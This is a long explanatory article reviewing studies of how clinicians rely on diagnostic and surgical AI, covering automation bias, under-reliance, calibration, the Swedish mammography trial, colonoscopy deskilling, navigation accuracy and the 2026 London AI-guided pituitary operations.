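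One remedy is for the device to show its confidence in each case. Gitau explains that a well-calibrated model is right in, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% confidence. Neural networks are often overconfident, and many devices show only a final answer, so a cell scored at 52% may look as certain to the pathologist as one scored at 99%. Gitau also recommends having the model pass doubtful cases to an expert instead of classifying them.

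Well-calibrated confidence can still mislead. If the device in the table displayed "99%" for all 10,000 patients, it would pass Gitau's test because it is right for 99% of them, but that score would be badly wrong for the 200. Developers would have to check the scores separately for each kind of patient, which they can do only for kinds they have thought of and have enough data on.

Clinicians therefore also need evidence about the patient in front of them. In surgical navigation, a surgeon can learn much more about the display's accuracy for this patient by checking it against a nearby landmark than from an average error measured in a simulation.

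## How clinicians respond when a diagnostic device is wrong

It may take months for anyone in a hospital to learn that a device was wrong. Researchers running an experiment already know which outputs are wrong, often because they planted the errors, so they can count how often clinicians follow bad advice and how often they ignore good advice.

### Wrong marks and missing marks

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

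| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, a mistake that leads to needless follow-up tests rather than missed cancers.

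The gap between the two columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with no suggestions. Help from right suggestions may account for some of the 80%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient.

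A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in the vessels. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. However, the nine readers were split into three groups, so one unusually careful expert could account for much of the difference between the inexperienced and very experienced readers.

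When the software misses a cancer, clinicians have no mark to inspect, as they would if it had marked the wrong spot. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They seem to have treated an unmarked image as partly cleared. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that a miss by the software can cause radiologists to miss the cancer too.

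### When a model has learned the wrong pattern

Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested what happens when a model is systematically biased, making errors that affect a whole class of patients. According to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, 457 clinicians read short written cases about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.

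Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell 11.3 points below it when they saw the biased predictions. If these figures held generally, about 28% of a device's predictions would have to be biased before it lowered accuracy on average. Even below that share, the device would lower accuracy for a group of patients whose predictions were nearly always biased.

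Clinicians did no better when they saw explanations of biased AI models, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations should have revealed the bias, because they showed that the models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Developers often add extra examples of a rare disease to the training data, which can produce a similar bias. In an online experiment that von Felten and colleagues ran with laypeople, a model trained on too many dengue cases roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue after seeing its advice. Participants also picked up the model's bias themselves, and their own first guesses drifted towards dengue as the experiment went on.

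Participants were also much less willing to accept correct advice from the biased model. When their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the biased one. They may have noticed that the biased model kept suggesting dengue and started ignoring its advice. Both models gave wrong advice in half the cases shown, so participants had good reason to be wary of either. Doctors know more about how rare dengue is in Europe, and nobody has shown that they would react the same way.

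### A pull towards the AI's number

Many diagnostic devices output a number, and clinicians can shift their own estimate part of the way towards it without accepting it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit.

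A common form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert first disagreed with the AI about whether the sample met the threshold, then switched to the AI's answer. Switching corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Dividing those 38 cases by all 560 estimates gives the study's 7% rate of automation bias. The rate is low partly because experts could make this mistake only when their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Among those cases, the rate must be higher.

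Nevertheless, the AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But among the experts whose estimates crossed the threshold, slightly more moved to the wrong side than to the correct one, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at the average error.

The experts gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 against 0.55). An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up near 30%, across the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, giving too much weight to a number one has been shown. But they cite research suggesting that moving halfway towards independent advice is generally rational, because averaging two estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each. The experts still moved towards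 the AI when its estimates were poor, although they moved less, and this is better evidence of bias.

The 38 mistakes were split evenly, with 19 made under time pressure and 19 without it, but time pressure increased their average error from 19.4 to 27.8 points. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Some of the changes in the estimates may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

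### The dispute over wrong advice from a language model

Language models explain their diagnoses in fluent prose, which could make wrong answers more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for one group and planted errors in three of the six for the other.

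Physicians who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and in 76.1% with the planted errors.

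Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu counter that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so a mistaken colleague or a textbook misprint might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. They also reject uniform scepticism, arguing that the weight physicians give a model's advice should depend on how its performance compares with their own. If the model is right more often, a physician who distrusts everything it produces will make more mistakes.

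An earlier experiment supports the critics' first point. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly worse under either label. Sánchez also concludes that this kind of over-reliance is not specific to machines. The experiment is good evidence, but it tested only short advice about X-rays. Physicians might still defer more to a long, confident argument if they think a language model produced it.

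Every physician in the Pakistan trial had access to advice labelled as AI, so the trial cannot settle the question or show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. In two other trials with similar grading, American physicians without AI scored about 75%, close to the 73.3% scored by the group whose advice contained planted errors. The three good recommendations may therefore have roughly made up for the three bad ones. This comparison is rough because the physicians differed between the trials, and the cases may have too.

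The physicians may also have behaved reasonably. They knew that ChatGPT usually does well on such cases, and they had no warning that the researchers had corrupted half of its answers. As in the earlier example of the hundredth case, following a source that is usually right can be the best policy even when it leads to an error. Judging the physicians' behavior requires knowing whether they missed signs that a careful doctor would have caught, which the published scores don't show.

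An experiment could separate the two readings. Physicians would first record their own diagnosis. One group would then get wrong advice labeled as coming from a language model, another would get the same advice labeled as coming from a senior colleague, and a third would get no advice. Qazi and colleagues would be right that automation is part of the problem if the advice did more damage under the AI label, and the critics would be right if the damage was the same.

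To answer the question about scepticism, researchers could run a separate comparison between physicians told to doubt every recommendation and physicians told how often the model and doctors like them are right about such cases. The critics should expect the second group to do better overall, especially with a model that is usually right. In a later article, summarised in *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* (2026), Rodman and Zwaan similarly want researchers to ask whether a clinician and a model together reason better than the clinician alone.

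The critics seem to have the stronger argument about causes, given the X-ray experiment. But a wrong diagnosis still harms the patient, even if a colleague's bad advice would have done the same damage. Hospitals still need some protection against wrong recommendations, and general warnings about machines are unlikely to provide it.

### Good advice ignored

In the X-ray experiment, radiologists as a group also showed a bias against AI, rating advice lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, although human experts had written all of it. Physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not show this bias. The bias does not seem to have protected the radiologists much, since Gaube and colleagues found that inaccurate advice did harm under either label.

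The loss of accuracy from discounting good advice is clearest when the model is much better than its users. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without the model and 15.7 days with its estimates. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have reduced theirs by another six days if they had copied its answers.

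The ten clinicians varied widely around the average in how often they agreed with the model. Two agreed every time, while another agreed in only about a third of cases. When the clinicians also saw explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. They do not normally estimate age by eye, which makes it more surprising that they did not defer to the model more often.

Physicians have also failed to benefit from a strong language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their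 first impression, but tested neither explanation.

A follow-up trial with the same cases suggests that how clinicians worked with the AI was at least part of the problem. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American clinicians a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for collaborating. The clinician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis.

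| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their answer before seeing the AI's | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Without AI, clinicians scored 12 points below the model. They scored 7 points higher than without AI when they answered first and then saw the AI's view, and 10 points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. The model alone was no better than in the earlier trial, so the improvement probably came from the new way of working. Greater familiarity with AI may also have helped, since only 8% of the clinicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

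Among clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's view, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12, or 8% of cases. Nearly all the drops were one point out of four. In real patients, the consequences would depend greatly on which point was lost.

### Why screening improved anyway

If clinicians follow wrong advice and ignore right advice, we might expect AI to do little good in practice. The largest trial in this field found otherwise. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Sánchez gives the figures from all three reports on the trial:

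| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had no more false alarms than the comparison group, and radiologists had 44% less reading. That reduction means most mammograms in the AI group had only one human reader.

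The last row is directly relevant to the eye-tracking study. If radiologists had relaxed so much that they missed many cancers the AI had not marked, more cancers should have been found between screenings. Slightly fewer were found, and though the difference could be due to chance, the result makes a large hidden increase unlikely.

The two findings are compatible because an experiment on wrong advice includes only cases where the AI fails, while a trial includes all cases. In the following hypothetical example of 100 cancers, the figures for the cancers that the AI misses follow the eye-tracking study, and the others are invented so that the totals come close to the Swedish ones.

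| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cancers that the AI marks | 67 | 77 |
| 10 cancers that the AI misses | 7 | 4 |
| All 100 cancers | 74 | 81 |

In this example, the AI helps radiologists find ten cancers and causes them to miss three, so screening finds seven more cancers overall. The three women whose cancers are missed are still worse off than they would have been without the AI, and no one could identify them from the trial's totals. The table also shows the harm of under-reliance, since radiologists who dismissed every mark would find the three cancers but miss the ten.

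The trial used one AI system in one country's screening programme, and did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. It is still much stronger evidence about the overall effect of AI in mammography than any of the laboratory studies.

### Which remedies have worked

Many plans for using AI in medicine rely on clinicians to catch its errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. Researchers have tried several ways to improve how people review it.

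Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have a poor record. They did not protect clinicians from the biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' study. In the fetal-age study, the average error fell from 15.7 to 14.3 days with explanations, a difference that could be chance. Some clinicians did worse with them, but the clinicians as a group became slightly more confident. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and only slightly further, to 88.5%, when the software also highlighted the parts of the image behind each prediction.

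Part of the problem is that researchers often judge explanations by whether they increase trust. Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, reviewed ten studies and found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in five. In one study of chemotherapy prescribing, clinicians accepted more recommendations when they came with explanations, but were no better at spotting the incorrect ones. More encouragingly, annotations on X-rays helped emergency and internal medicine physicians make more accurate diagnoses, though they didn't help radiologists. An explanation may be useful mainly when it points to something the user can check but would not have found alone.

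In one trial, physicians did better when they were shown how much confidence to place in the AI's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports on 72 AI-trained physicians who diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a confidence score and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

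The traffic light showed the average rating that three language models from different families gave each recommendation, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a measure of ChatGPT's own confidence. The researchers' planted errors may have been easy for other models to detect. But models trained on similar data may share many of their natural mistakes, and the light would then be green when it should be red. The trial tested the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, so it doesn't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

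The trial by Everett and colleagues offers little support for reducing anchoring by asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer. Clinicians who answered first scored 3 points lower overall than those who saw the AI first, a difference that may be due to chance, and 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI's advice was mostly good and the researchers planted no errors in it, so the trial could not show whether deciding first protects clinicians from bad advice, which is worth testing with planted errors.

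In that trial, clinicians who decided first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to disregard those answers, but its supposedly independent list still moved towards them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should keep the clinician's answer out of the system until the model has produced its own.

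The evidence on training is thin. The physicians in Pakistan had all learned to evaluate AI output critically in 20 hours of training, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores. Their scores may have fallen further without the training, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The evidence is better for years of experience in the task itself. In the mammography, aneurysm and pathology studies, the most experienced people were the least swayed by the AI. Hospitals cannot give staff that experience quickly, and AI may make it harder to gain.

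### Does skill fade?

If experience is the best protection against wrong advice, it matters whether using AI weakens the skills that experience builds. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. While the software is on, doctors find more adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and in 40.4% without it.

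To see how doctors perform when AI is off, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the procedures.

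Sánchez accepts this as an early warning but not as proof that the doctors lost skill. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, and they compared two short periods in a single country. The season, the mix of patients or something else about the clinics may have changed between those periods. The mix of patients is a particular worry because once a centre has AI, staff may use it for some kinds of patient more than others, so those examined without it may no longer resemble the earlier patients. Even if the doctors did become less attentive, they may still have been able to recognise a polyp but got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark polyps, which they could break.

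A better study would introduce the software at different centres in a random order and regularly test every doctor without it, including for some months after removing it. That would separate the effect of AI from other changes over time and show whether any loss lasts. For now, the finding is most relevant to clinics that use AI only some of the time, or whose software might fail. A clinic that always uses the software would probably still find more adenomas than it did before adopting it.

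### From written cases to real patients

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted errors in 30% to 50% of cases to have enough to analyze. Real devices usually make fewer mistakes, so the total harm in practice should be smaller. But a clinician who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who has just caught two errors in ten minutes. Clinicians could therefore be more likely to follow a given wrong output in practice than in the laboratory.

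Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians received the history, examination and test results, so they did not have to decide what to ask or which test to order. Language models may have an advantage with such tidy summaries because their training data contain many like them. With a real patient, a doctor might notice something that contradicts the AI. The doctor might also be tired and have 20 more patients to see, a different kind of time pressure from a ten-second countdown.

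According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), no one has yet tested how sonographers react to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan. The fetal-age study used stored images.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, an accurate prediction doesn't help a doctor who already knows what it predicts, even if the doctor relies on it appropriately.

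Laboratory studies can miss how hard it is for clinicians to notice that a model performs poorly in practice. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. An independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge a model's accuracy across a whole hospital. They might have handled each alert sensibly without knowing how poor the model was.

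## How surgeons rely on guidance during an operation

Findings from experiments on diagnosis may not apply to how surgeons rely on a device. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a scan can look again, pull up last year's images or ask a colleague, but a surgeon with an instrument inside a patient's head may have only seconds and can't undo a cut.

The pituitary gland sits at the base of the brain in a bony hollow called the sella, with a carotid artery on either side and the optic nerves just above. To reach a pituitary tumour, the surgeon works through the nose, watching video from an endoscope, and has to open the bone in the right place. An error of a millimetre can lead to blindness, a stroke or death, according to Iraola Iribarren's *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight* (2026).

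In pituitary surgery, surgeons often can't see the arteries behind the bone and have to look for the impressions they leave on its surface. *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* explains that these impressions vary from person to person and that tumours often distort them. In BBC News' *Safer brain surgery using AI possible within two years*, the London neurosurgeon Hani Marcus says that too large an approach risks damaging critical structures, but one that is too small risks leaving tumour behind.

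The scan also becomes less accurate as the operation goes on, because soft tissue moves as the surgeon removes the tumour. The guidance may therefore be least accurate late in the operation, when the surgeon is working deepest.

### The landmark check

Since 2017, the FDA has advised surgeons to test a navigation system on the patient in front of them:

1. Put the tip of the navigated instrument on a landmark that is easy to identify, such as a bony edge.
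2. Compare the tip's true position with the position on the display.
3. Repeat this throughout the operation.
4. If the two disagree and troubleshooting doesn't help, stop relying on the system.

A surgeon who suspects an error can confirm the instrument's position with a new scan in the operating room, or carry on without navigation.

Surgeons can check the tracking by placing the instrument tip on a landmark and comparing this with the position on the display. The check works because they can see through the endoscope, independently of the tracking, that the tip is on the landmark. But it doesn't reveal every kind of error.

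| Source of error | Does the check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Poor registration, or a tracker that has slipped | Usually, if the landmark is near the target |
| Wrong calibration of one instrument | Only if the surgeon checks with that instrument |
| A tracker that slips after the check | Not until the next check |
| Soft tissue that has moved since the scan | Not if the landmark is bone |
| An artery labelled in the wrong place | No, because the tip's position is correct |

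The choice of landmark matters because a rotation error in the registration shifts points more the farther they are from the centre of rotation. With a two-degree error, a landmark 20 millimetres from the centre would be off by 0.7 millimetres, which a surgeon might well accept, while a target 80 millimetres from the centre would be off by 2.8 millimetres.

Whether a check reveals an error can also depend on the instrument used. In the 2023 TruDi recall, the display was wrong only for the curette, so a surgeon who checked with a different instrument would not have found the error.

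The last row of the table matters most for AI. A surgeon can check a label directly only if the structure is visible, but labels are most useful for hidden structures. To check the label on a hidden artery, the surgeon needs other evidence, such as a reading from a Doppler probe, which uses ultrasound to detect blood flow.

For registration, the FDA advises surgeons to proceed only if the system's estimate of its own error meets their clinical requirements. This is sensible, but the FDA doesn't specify how many millimetres of disagreement are too many, so the advice depends on surgeons judging small distances well.

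### What the accuracy figures mean

TruDi's specification allows an error of 2 millimetres root mean square. To calculate this, engineers square each error, average the squares and take the square root. Innolitics gives the test results for two versions:

| Test | Version | Error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking alone, on the bench | 2 | 0.55 mm | 0.7 mm |
| Tracking alone, on the bench | 3 | 0.55 mm | 0.2 mm |
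| Whole workflow, simulated | 2 | 1.1 mm | 0.2 mm |
| Whole workflow, simulated | 3 | 1.2 mm | 0.2 mm |

Accuracy is harder to measure in real operations because nobody knows exactly where the instrument's tip is. In UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), Martin Citardi and colleagues tried to measure the accuracy of TruDi version 2.3 during routine sinus operations. They saved snapshots at chosen places in the anatomy, and one experienced surgeon later estimated the error in each. They also used the system's log to calculate the error separately.

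The error was under 1 millimetre in 80% of the measurements, and the average error was under 1.5 millimetres in every part of the sinuses. This is good evidence that TruDi usually works well, though the evidence depends partly on one person's reading of the snapshots. Citardi said some surgeons report errors of more than 3 millimetres in practice.

Senior surgeons got more accurate results than trainees, and Citardi noted that the person doing the registration is often the least experienced in the room. He also said surgeons tend to overestimate their own accuracy. If so, some may accept a landmark check they should reject.

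Even a system that meets its specification can sometimes be badly wrong. Suppose TruDi's errors were random, equally large in all three directions, and just within the limit of 2 millimetres. The average squared error would be 4, or 4/3 in each direction, so the standard deviation in each direction would be √(4/3), or about 1.15 millimetres. If the errors also follow the usual bell curve, we can work out how often the total error would exceed a given distance:

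| Error greater than | Share of readings |
|---|---|
| 2 mm | 39% |
| 3 mm | 8% |
| 4 mm | 0.7% |

About one reading in 135 would be off by more than twice the specified figure. If the errors were as small as in the simulated test, only a few readings in a million would be off by that much.

The calculation assumes that each reading's error is independent of the one before. At TruDi's ten readings a second, an error above 4 millimetres would then appear about four times a minute. The icon would jump around, and the surgeon would soon learn to wait for it to settle.

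Real errors are often systematic, meaning they push every reading the same way. If the registration is wrong or the tracker has slipped, the icon sits steadily in the wrong place and looks reliable, and taking more readings doesn't help. Such an error would make nearly every reading bad in a few operations, rather than a few readings bad in every operation.

Systematic errors also add to random ones. If a slipped tracker shifted every reading by 3 millimetres, and the random errors stayed as they are in the table, about 30% of readings, instead of 0.7%, would be off by more than 4 millimetres. Large errors in practice are therefore more likely to come from faults like this than from the small random errors that engineers measure on a bench. The landmark check is designed to find such faults.

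### Can a display make surgeons more wary?

Surgeons cannot check an AI outline of a hidden structure by touching a landmark, so a display might show how far to trust the outline. Hudson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, tested this online with 70 clinicians who had experience of pituitary surgery. They randomly assigned half to a basic program that outlined the sella on videos of operations, and half to an enhanced version. The enhanced version came with an explanation of the model and its previous publications, and labelled each outline with its reliability. Sixty-four clinicians finished, 31 with the basic version and 33 with the enhanced one.

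Each participant outlined the sella in six clips, first alone and then with the AI's outline available. The AI's performance declined over the first five clips, but the sixth was out of order. After each attempt, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7. The researchers graded each outline with the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

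| | Basic | Enhanced | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trust when the AI did best | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.521 |
| Median trust when the AI did worst | 3.67 | 3.00 | 0.035 |
| Median trust in the final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 | 0.019 |

When the AI did badly, trust fell further with the enhanced display, as the designers had hoped. But most of the fall also occurred with the basic version, where trust dropped from 5.00 to 3.67. Experienced clinicians could evidently see for themselves that some outlines were poor. The enhanced display's extra effect is also statistically fragile, because neither of the two smaller p-values would remain significant after a strict correction for three comparisons.

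Hudson and colleagues treat the lower trust during the final clip as a lasting benefit of the enhanced display. But if the AI did better on this clip than on its worst one, as it presumably did, users of that display may have been too slow to trust the AI again.

The AI helped participants draw better outlines. The enhanced display changed how participants felt about the AI, but those who used it did not perform significantly differently from those who used the basic display on either the AI's best clip or its worst. On the best clip, senior clinicians scored 0.95 with the enhanced display and 0.90 with the basic one, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.066).

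The enhanced display may have a practical benefit when the AI is inaccurate. In those cases, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.07 with the enhanced display and 0.21 with the basic one. If the narrower spread means fewer people drew very bad outlines, it could matter more in surgery than a small improvement in the average. The trial can't show which part of the enhanced display was responsible, and it used recorded video, so a bad outline couldn't harm a patient.

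Surgeons seem to like knowing how certain an AI is. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons several ways of explaining an AI outline. The surgeons preferred a percentage or a colour map of the AI's certainty to a bare outline. But the displays were mock-ups with invented values, so the survey did not test whether such displays would help surgeons.

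### Better technique, more work

In a companion study, *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, 15 trainee and 4 expert surgeons removed simulated tumours with and without AI guidance, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Their average score for surgical technique was 19.8 with the AI and 17.3 without it.

The study reports that the benefit depended on experience, with trainees improving from 16.6 to 19.2 while experts stayed "high and stable." The published averages don't fit this well. If all 19 surgeons completed both rounds, the experts must have improved from about 20 to about 22, nearly as large a gain as the trainees'. Four experts are too few to tell whether that gain was real, but their results give little support to the claim that experts didn't benefit.

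The AI also made the work more demanding. Surgeons' ratings of their workload rose by nearly a fifth, from 22.3 to 26.4. They had another source of information to look at and evaluate.

All the participants considered the system a useful training tool, but people can do better with guidance without learning the skill. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants* (2025), a pilot study by Nelson, Kas and colleagues, 24 novices learned to steer a simulated camera. One group practised with a view of the whole workspace, another with directions on how to move, and a third without help. In a final test without help, the directions group took significantly longer paths than the wider-view group. Neither differed significantly from the group that had practised without help, though, and each group had only eight people.

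Some older systems could stop the instrument as well as give directions. Manzey, Luz and colleagues (2011), in *Automation in Surgery*, studied "navigated control," which does this automatically when the instrument gets too close to a structure the surgeon wants to protect. They tested it with 14 surgical novices on a simulated mastoidectomy, an operation to drill away bone behind the ear. Seven experienced surgeons who tried the same kind of simulation got better results with the system and showed fewer physical signs of effort, but they worked more slowly.

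An automatic stop protects better than a display when the surgeon is looking elsewhere, but it depends on the same tracking. If the system places the drill 2 millimetres further from the nerve than it really is, the stop will come 2 millimetres too late, and a surgeon who is waiting for it may not be ready to act.

### What surgeons miss while they look at the guidance

Guidance can also draw surgeons' attention away from everything else. People concentrating on one thing often fail to notice another in plain sight, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found four studies of whether augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a surgeon's view, makes this worse.

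In the best-known study, by Dixon and colleagues in 2013, ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope towards a target. Those who saw outlines of the anatomy on the video got closer to the target, but they were more likely to miss unexpected problems that were clearly visible, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

Another experiment points to a different cause, mental load. Participants watched a video of robotic kidney surgery with a solid overlay, a wireframe overlay or no overlay, and some also had to count instrument movements. Counting significantly affected whether they noticed foreign objects in the picture, but the overlay did not. AI guidance may still contribute to the problem, because it increased surgeons' workload in the pituitary simulation.

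### The London operations of 2026

In August 2026, University College London Hospitals announced what it called the first brain surgery guided live by AI. The patient, Rhys Hibbert, had an 11-millimetre pituitary tumour that threatened his sight. According to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*, the operation took place in May and his vision recovered quickly.

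The AI had a smaller role in the trial than the headlines suggested. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analysed the endoscope's video and drew outlines on a second monitor. The surgeon operated from the usual picture, which the AI did not alter. The outlines appeared only when someone pressed a foot pedal, which the team did while getting their bearings before opening the bone and the membrane behind it. Surgeons normally also use image guidance and a Doppler probe at that stage.

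The researchers used the AI system as a training tool rather than as the main support for decisions, because pituitary surgery is so risky and the system was so new. The Patient.info summary of the trial's registration likewise describes separate screens for junior doctors and nurses. The charity brainstrust emphasised that the AI made no decisions about treatment.

This caution was justified in the first operation, when the AI outlined only the sella, the area the surgeon needs to open, and its outline wrongly extended over a carotid artery. A surgeon who followed the outline exactly could have cut towards the artery. The team removed the whole tumour without complications.

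The researchers then added outlines of the arteries. In tests on videos from 13 patients before the trial, the model had marked 88% of the sella's area but only 13.6% of the carotid arteries' area. Nearly half of what it marked as artery was something else. So an area with no outline may still contain an artery. Surgeons could easily forget this, since breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked.

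The system's confidence score is the model's average confidence across the area it has marked, so an artery that it misses completely gets no score, and surgeons would get no warning from it. The researchers retrained the model between operating sessions, and by the last operation the artery outlines were more accurate and steadier.

The trial enrolled eight patients, but the AI worked for only six. A start-up fault in the computer stopped it on the day of the second and third operations, and the surgeons went ahead without it. Neither patient had surgical complications. This shows that a team can lose its AI and still operate safely, but also that a good outcome can't be credited to the AI. Hibbert's sight could have improved just as much without it, because removing the tumour took the pressure off his optic nerves.

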